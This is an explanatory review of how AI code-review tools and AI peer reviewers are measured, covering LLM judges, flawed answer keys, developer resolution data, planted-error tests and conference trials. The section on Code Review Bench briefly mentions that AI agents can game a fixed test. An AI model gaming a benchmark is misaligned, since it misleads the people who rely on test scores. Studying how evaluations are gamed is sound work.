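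Gemini Code Assist ranked third of nine tools for usefulness and eighth for finding the known bugs. Someone choosing a tool by the usefulness of its comments would have picked it over GPT-5-mini with self-reflection, which found four times as many of the bugs.

The two measures can agree. Self-reflection raised both scores for every model, although GPT-5.2's gain in bugs found could be due to chance. In a single pass, the four models also ranked in the same order on both measures. Usefulness would therefore have been a decent guide for choosing among those models, but it was a very poor guide to the commercial tool.

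The 78.0% figure is uncertain because LLM judges, rather than developers, decided which comments were useful. It is the average of three judges' scores, 58.1%, 77.7% and 98.1%. The judges also had instructions to label a comment as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to call it valid, which favoured the tools.

Pereira and colleagues also tried two other sets of judging instructions on GPT-5.2's comments. When GPT-5.4 judged the single-pass reviews, it called 99.1% of the comments useful under the standard instructions, 94.3% under a strict version and only 35.4% under a version meant to be lenient. The share of known bugs it counted as found varied much less, at 31.0%, 24.7% and 23.6% respectively. The judges also nearly agreed on the share of known bugs that Gemini Code Assist had found, with scores between 7.5% and 8.6%. Deciding whether a comment describes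 a particular bug is evidently a much clearer task than deciding whether it is useful.

The detection figure has a different weakness: each case has only one labelled bug, so 8.1% is not the share of all bugs that Gemini Code Assist finds. If a pull request contained three bugs and the tool found only the two unlabelled ones, it would get no credit for detection despite making two useful comments. Tools that write more comments also have more chances to find the labelled bug, and GPT-5.2 with self-reflection wrote about nine per pull request.

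The judges may also have missed some comments that identified a known bug. When three expert developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments, the Claude judge agreed with the majority on 71.7% of them. Most of its errors were comments about the known bug that it labelled as ordinary valid suggestions, which would make the measured detection rate too low.

### Errors in the answer keys

Other tests of review tools also rely on incomplete lists of issues. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark AACR-Bench partly because pull request comments are noisy and incomplete, which limits what a test can detect if its list of issues is drawn from them.

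A test that lists one bug per case can also fail to penalize false alarms. *AI code review benchmarks*, an overview by Qodo, which sells a review tool, describes a competitor's test that traces 50 bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Unrelated false alarms don't affect the catch rate in that test.

Labels can also be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* examined programs that an earlier study had used to measure false alarms. For one group, it found that the checking code defined its tests but never ran them, so the code had passed all 533 supposedly correct programs along with 252 buggy ones. Later checks with specific inputs found defects in 79 programs that the study's own audit had accepted as correct. A reviewer that rejected one of those programs for the right reason would have been counted as raising a false alarm.

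Careful relabelling doesn't remove all doubt. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed the usual tests, but 60 failed stricter ones and were initially labelled wrong. The researchers then rechecked every label and changed eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

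Even after this correction, the models accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches at every level of effort, which would be alarming for an automatic gate. But for 32 of the 55, the task description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so some apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals.

### Which comments developers act on

Open-source projects publicly record how developers respond to individual comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They counted a comment as resolved when somebody on the project marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub.

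| Agent | Comments | Resolved | Functional defects as a share of resolved comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Copilot had the highest rate, but only 18.1% of its resolved comments concerned missing or incorrect functionality, compared with nearly all of those from Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments suggested a different approach or better documentation.

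In the pooled published counts, developers acted on about 67% of comments about how the code works and 74% of comments about matters such as structure, naming and documentation. That seven-point gap is too small to explain Copilot's 18-point lead over Codex. Cynthia and colleagues suggest that part of the rest may come from developers' familiarity with each agent and how projects build it into their workflow. The resolution rates can't show which agent finds the most bugs.

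Of the features the researchers measured, the best predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was a code change they could apply directly. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included one and 64.6% of those that didn't. Clarity, relevance and conciseness, as scored by an LLM, made very little difference.

The comments that developers acted on weren't longer either. Their median length was 356 characters, compared with 405 for the others, a difference too small to matter much in practice. This contrasts with the experiment in which raters gave padded paper reviews higher scores. Those raters didn't have to act on what they read, whereas a developer has to turn the comment into a change. But the field data are observational, and agents may write longer comments about harder problems.

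Unresolved comments are a poor measure of false alarms. Only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so developers gave no reason for leaving the rest unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions with replies. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was written that way on purpose, often for reasons the agent couldn't have seen. The developer said the agent was wrong in only 67.

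Resolved comments are ambiguous too, since someone can close a discussion without finding the comment useful. Together, the measured features predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance. Acceptance evidently depends a lot on factors outside the comment, such as who is reading it and how soon the change has to go out.

### What explanations and fixes add

Developers are more likely to act on a comment that includes a fix, so a company that wants a higher acceptance rate should attach one to every comment. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested how this affects the number of bugs caught. Six models judged short Python and Java programs under two sets of instructions, one asking only for a verdict and the other also asking for an explanation and a fix.

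Asking the models to explain and fix bugs as well as give a verdict barely changed the share of bugs they caught. They accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also explained and fixed. The additional tasks raised false alarms by 5.4 percentage points on the study's main labels, and by 2.2 points after programs labeled "correct" that were defective were reclassified. The table shows the expected results for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, using the corrected labels.

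| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The plain verdict is better if only catch rate and false-alarm rate count. Most developers would probably still prefer the longer review, and they would have good reason to. When the models correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strictest sets of tests. LLM judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual bug. A developer who gets two more false alarms but nine working fixes may well save time, although nobody measured this.

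The result provides little evidence about harder code, because the models already caught about 99% of the bugs without explaining anything, which left explanations almost no room to improve the catch rate. No developers took part, so the study didn't test whether explanations help people reach better verdicts.

When the models wrongly rejected programs that still counted as correct after the extra checks, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A developer who accepted one of these fixes would break working code, but the tool's acceptance rate would rise.

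### What developers say about the comments

One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI reviewers sometimes make comments that look sensible but aren't, and that people introduce problems by changing their code in response. Another said that the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it, which is what OpenAI feared.

Developers surveyed in the study reported how often they ran into particular problems with AI comments. The table gives the share who said "about half the time" or more.

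| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| The comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| The author didn't engage with the comments | 45% |
| The comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |

The most common complaint is about missed issues, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure. Developers notice some of these omissions, presumably because they or their colleagues review the same code. A survey can therefore reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the click data, though it can't count the bugs that people also missed.

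Even so, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their own reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. A tool that misses important issues may still find some that the developer would have overlooked. But nobody compared these opinions with the bugs that reached users.

Among respondents who had seen AI comments on pull requests they reviewed, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% mostly ignored them. Checking takes time, which may partly explain why developers who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume. They reported slightly more difficulty, but the interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to use AI rather than result from it.

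### A benchmark with both kinds of test

*Code Review Bench*, from the AI company Martian, scores review tools both on known issues and on what developers do. Martian publishes the test cases and scoring code for anyone to use. In the project's README, it complains that without a shared test, every company evaluates its own product. It also warns that AI agents can game a fixed test, and it intends the two parts of the benchmark to check each other.

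The offline part uses 50 pull requests from five large open-source projects. According to shmulc's *Stop "Vibe Merging"*, people have verified the list of issues in each pull request, and an LLM judge compares a tool's comments with that list to calculate precision and recall. Qodo counts 173 issues in total, or more than three each, so this part is less affected by the problem of having only one labelled bug per pull request.

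The online part tracks tools used in public projects and has no list of issues. According to *AI Code Review*, a page by another vendor, CodeAnt, a comment counts as correct if the developer changes the code afterward. The data for January and February 2026 covered more than 200,000 pull requests.

If a tool's offline score jumps but developers act on its comments no more often than before, the vendor may have tuned the tool to the 50 known cases. If developers keep fixing a type of problem that isn't on the offline list, the list is probably incomplete. Neither the offline score nor the record of developers' fixes can reveal a bug that is missing from the list and that no developer fixes.

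Like the figures OpenHands publishes for its review bot, the online scores use the names of ground-truth measures. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026) reports that the company's tool led the online ranking on July 30, 2026, with 76.2% precision and 50.6% recall. The recall score isn't based on a list of bugs, so it doesn't mean the tool finds half of all bugs.

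A tool's online scores can also depend on whether a person or a coding agent makes the change. In a later analysis of more than 500,000 pull requests, Martian found that people were closely involved in AI code review in some projects, while in others the process was mostly automated. If a coding agent edits the code after every comment, nearly all of the comments will count as correct, including the false ones. Reporting the online scores separately for the two kinds of project would show how much of a tool's precision depends on such agents.

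## Peer review: surveys of satisfaction and tests with planted errors

Most criticisms of a scientific paper, unlike many bug reports, can't be checked quickly. Conference organizers who try out AI reviewers have therefore asked people what they thought of the reviews, while researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the AI caught. The AI reviewer at one large conference was tested both ways.

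### The AAAI-26 survey

For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in its main track one AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that a system built on GPT-5 wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

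Authors and committee members (the reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them) could fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI. They rated statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for accurately identifying technical errors. AI reviews also led by 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered and by 0.48 for thoroughness.

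But respondents also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). As with CriticGPT's longer critiques, reviews that make more correct claims can also make more incorrect ones.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

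### Who answered, and what they knew

Respondents chose whether to take part. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews, so they covered fewer than 9% of those reviews even if each was about a different review. Before the pilot, 57.8% had expected AI reviews to be useful, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. But so may people with a grievance, so it is hard to say which way self-selection biased the results.

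The mix of respondents also differed. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews, and the overall figures pool authors with committee members. If authors scored every review half a point lower than committee members did, the pooled scores would favour AI reviews by about 0.18 points even if both kinds were equally good. That isn't enough to explain a gap of 0.67. Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found that AI's advantages were larger among authors.

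AI reviews at AAAI probably scored higher than human ones partly because they could not recommend rejection, so an author annoyed by such a recommendation could only hold it against a human reviewer. In their NeurIPS study, Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review that favoured accepting the paper and one that favoured rejecting it. The two reviews had similar lengths and similar ratings from people who hadn't written the paper. Authors still scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, while ratings by non-authors showed no strong trend of this kind. At AAAI, authors rated AI reviews higher for thoroughness whether their papers were accepted or rejected, but this doesn't rule out the same bias, because even an accepted paper may have had one hostile reviewer.

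Respondents also knew which review came from an AI. In the experiment on news comments, an AI label made people more critical of bad arguments, so respondents could have judged the AI reviews more harshly because of the label. They could also have judged them more generously, because 55.6% said the reviews went beyond what they had expected from AI, and that surprise may have made them more lenient.

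In a small study at a cardiology journal, *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) rewrote 41 AI reviews and 77 human reviews of the same 40 manuscripts into one template, removing typical signs of AI writing. Two editors then scored the reviews without being told which were which. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. AI reviews can therefore score higher than human ones even when a study tries to hide their source, though the editors may still have recognized the style.

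Despite the higher scores, the AI's recommendation matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the human reviewers' majority recommendation. That difference could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers also had an advantage, since the journal presumably had their reviews when it decided.

### The same system on planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also built a test from 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before. A language model made 783 altered versions, each with one planted error, and another model judged whether the review of each version identified that error. The table compares the AAAI-26 system with a single prompt asking for a review.

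| Type of planted error | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports them) | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations (such as a missing baseline) | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance (the relation to earlier work) | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The system runs one stage for each type of error and then compiles a final review. The stage for significance caught 53.2% of the errors of that type, so the final review left out some errors the system had already found.

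The test shows that the full system catches more planted errors than a single prompt does, but it can't confirm the survey's ranking of AI above humans because no human reviewers took it. To check that ranking, human reviewers would have to read the altered papers in the time they normally spend on a review.

Older trials suggest that reviewers might not be very good at finding errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one in which 221 reviewers at a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. But the errors and papers were different from those behind the 63.9% figure, so comparing it with a third would be a mistake.

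The test also has no unaltered papers to measure false alarms, so it can't check the complaint that AI reviews contain more errors. It may even reward nitpicking. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were valid errors a review should mention and nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other four. If that sample is typical, a sensible reviewer would leave out about a quarter of the planted errors and get a lower score for doing so.

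An evaluator can be less sure that planted errors are real when a language model does the planting and people check only a sample.

### What every system missed

Litvak tested eleven systems on the 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

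All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, the deleted text included details of the preregistration (registering the analysis plan in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information.

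This fits the earlier results on answer keys and clinical notes, where models were also much worse at noticing what was missing. It doesn't show that AI reviewers miss most omissions in papers, because Litvak gives no separate catch rate for deletions, and some of the 93 errors that systems caught may have been deletions too.

Litvak did not measure false positives. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, and a reader would have to sort through them to find all 93 errors the systems caught. Many comments are presumably duplicates, and others may be correct criticisms of the original papers, but nobody knows how many are wrong. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made half as many comments and caught 60.

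### Adding a measure of false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and used clean copies to measure false positives. Their own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, while the best single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 61.3%. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

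Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the main source of false positives was wrong claims about mathematics. But the method counted only clear claims of error and excluded points that were tentative or open to interpretation, so a review full of quibbles could still have a low rate.

Two small open models each caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. Its developers had trained one of them, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences. Small models may be too weak for this task, but the result suggests that learning to write like a reviewer isn't enough to find errors.

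*To Err Is Human* (2025) used different methods to measure an AI tool's precision and its catch rate. For precision, people checked 316 mistakes that the tool had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). For the catch rate, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the tool found 60.0% of them. Combining the two methods is practical, although the precision figure describes mistakes already in published papers and the catch rate describes planted ones.

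### Users' votes and planted errors

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports both planted-error scores and users' votes for OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer. Running on GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of planted errors. On a public website, where it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, users gave its comments 407 likes and 283 dislikes.

Those votes cover only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments that users saw. An AI judge sorted the disliked comments by likely reason, and attributed 38.5% to false positives and 17.3% to trivial nitpicks. It classed another 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. So the votes point to a real weakness that the planted errors couldn't measure, but users also voted against some correct comments because they were unwelcome.

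Users could also mark a comment as resolved. They did this for 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked, probably because many used the button to dismiss a comment. An acceptance rate based on that button would have been higher for the disliked comments.

Nguyen and colleagues' third measure was how often a system made more comments on the weaker of two papers, as judged by citations, acceptance decisions and review scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did so 83% of the time and Reviewer3 80% of the time, but Reviewer3 caught only 26.5% of the planted errors. It lists a few high-priority problems per paper, which seems to be enough to tell strong papers from weak ones but not to find a particular error. An editor deciding which papers to reject might be happy with either tool, but an author checking a proof would need one that catches more errors than Reviewer3.

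### Judging one criticism at a time

Having experts judge each criticism in a review is a middle way between asking people whether they like the review and counting the planted errors it catches. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models that could also read the papers' code and supplementary files.

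The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then judged whether those with at least some significance came with enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the top significance rating and had enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer.

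| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers were the most accurate, but GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that passed all three tests. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best humans on that measure. These results partly support the AAAI survey, where respondents thought AI reviews raised valuable points but made more mistakes.

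The shares don't account for the number of criticisms each reviewer made. The AI models could make at most five per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine. In total, 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for the AI models. It may also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out minor ones such as typos.

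Expert judgement is also uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct and 59.9% of the time on its significance. The first figure overstates their reliability, because most criticisms were correct and two raters who usually said "correct" would often agree by chance. The scientists could probably also tell which criticisms came from AI, because these followed a fixed format of a claim, quotations and comments.

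Kim and colleagues could compare the reviewers with one another, although their method can't reveal what all the reviewers missed. They used an AI judge to match criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper. The three AI models together raised 59.2% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. Of the AI criticisms, 26.0% matched nothing from the human reviewers, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those to be correct.

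AI reviewers also sometimes complain that something is missing when the paper contains it. The scientists described this problem in 37 of their 260 written comments about the AI models' weaknesses. One AI review criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. An AI reviewer instructed to look harder for missing information might catch more of Litvak's deletions but also make more false complaints.

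The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN didn't provide enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but the expert called it irrelevant because CERN normally keeps that information internal. A test with planted errors couldn't score such a criticism, and a reader from another field might have found it impressive.

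### The ICLR trial

AI can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR, another large AI conference. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the earlier preprint. The AI system read a human reviewer's submitted review and privately suggested how to make vague comments more specific, fix misunderstandings and remove unprofessional remarks. It was not meant to suggest new criticisms of the paper.

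The researchers randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 reviews received it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Reviewers who updated their reviews adopted an average of 69.3% of the suggestions they received, but all reviewers together adopted only 17.7% of suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews from before and after the feedback, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of them. Thakkar and colleagues had picked pairs in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure applies to reviewers who took the advice. The study did not compare these reviews with ones that people had revised without AI help. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar do not mention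 how the pairs were selected and write that the feedback "improved review quality in 89% of the cases".

The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Reviewers who chose to revise may have been more diligent anyway, so it is fairer to compare everyone selected for feedback, whose reviews grew by 21 words, with everyone in the control group, whose reviews grew by 7. Length bias could account for some of the 89%, but probably not most of it, since much heavier padding had a smaller effect in Goldberg and colleagues' trial. However, each rater in that trial saw only one version.

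The extra words were only sometimes useful. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer corrected the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The comment became longer and more specific, but the reviewer had apparently not thought any further about the paper.

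The judges looked for clarity, specificity and usefulness to authors, the same qualities the AI system was designed to improve. The comparison did not show whether the criticisms were correct or whether the reviewers had missed errors.

Authors' replies were 48 words (6%) longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though a longer review also gives authors more to answer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.
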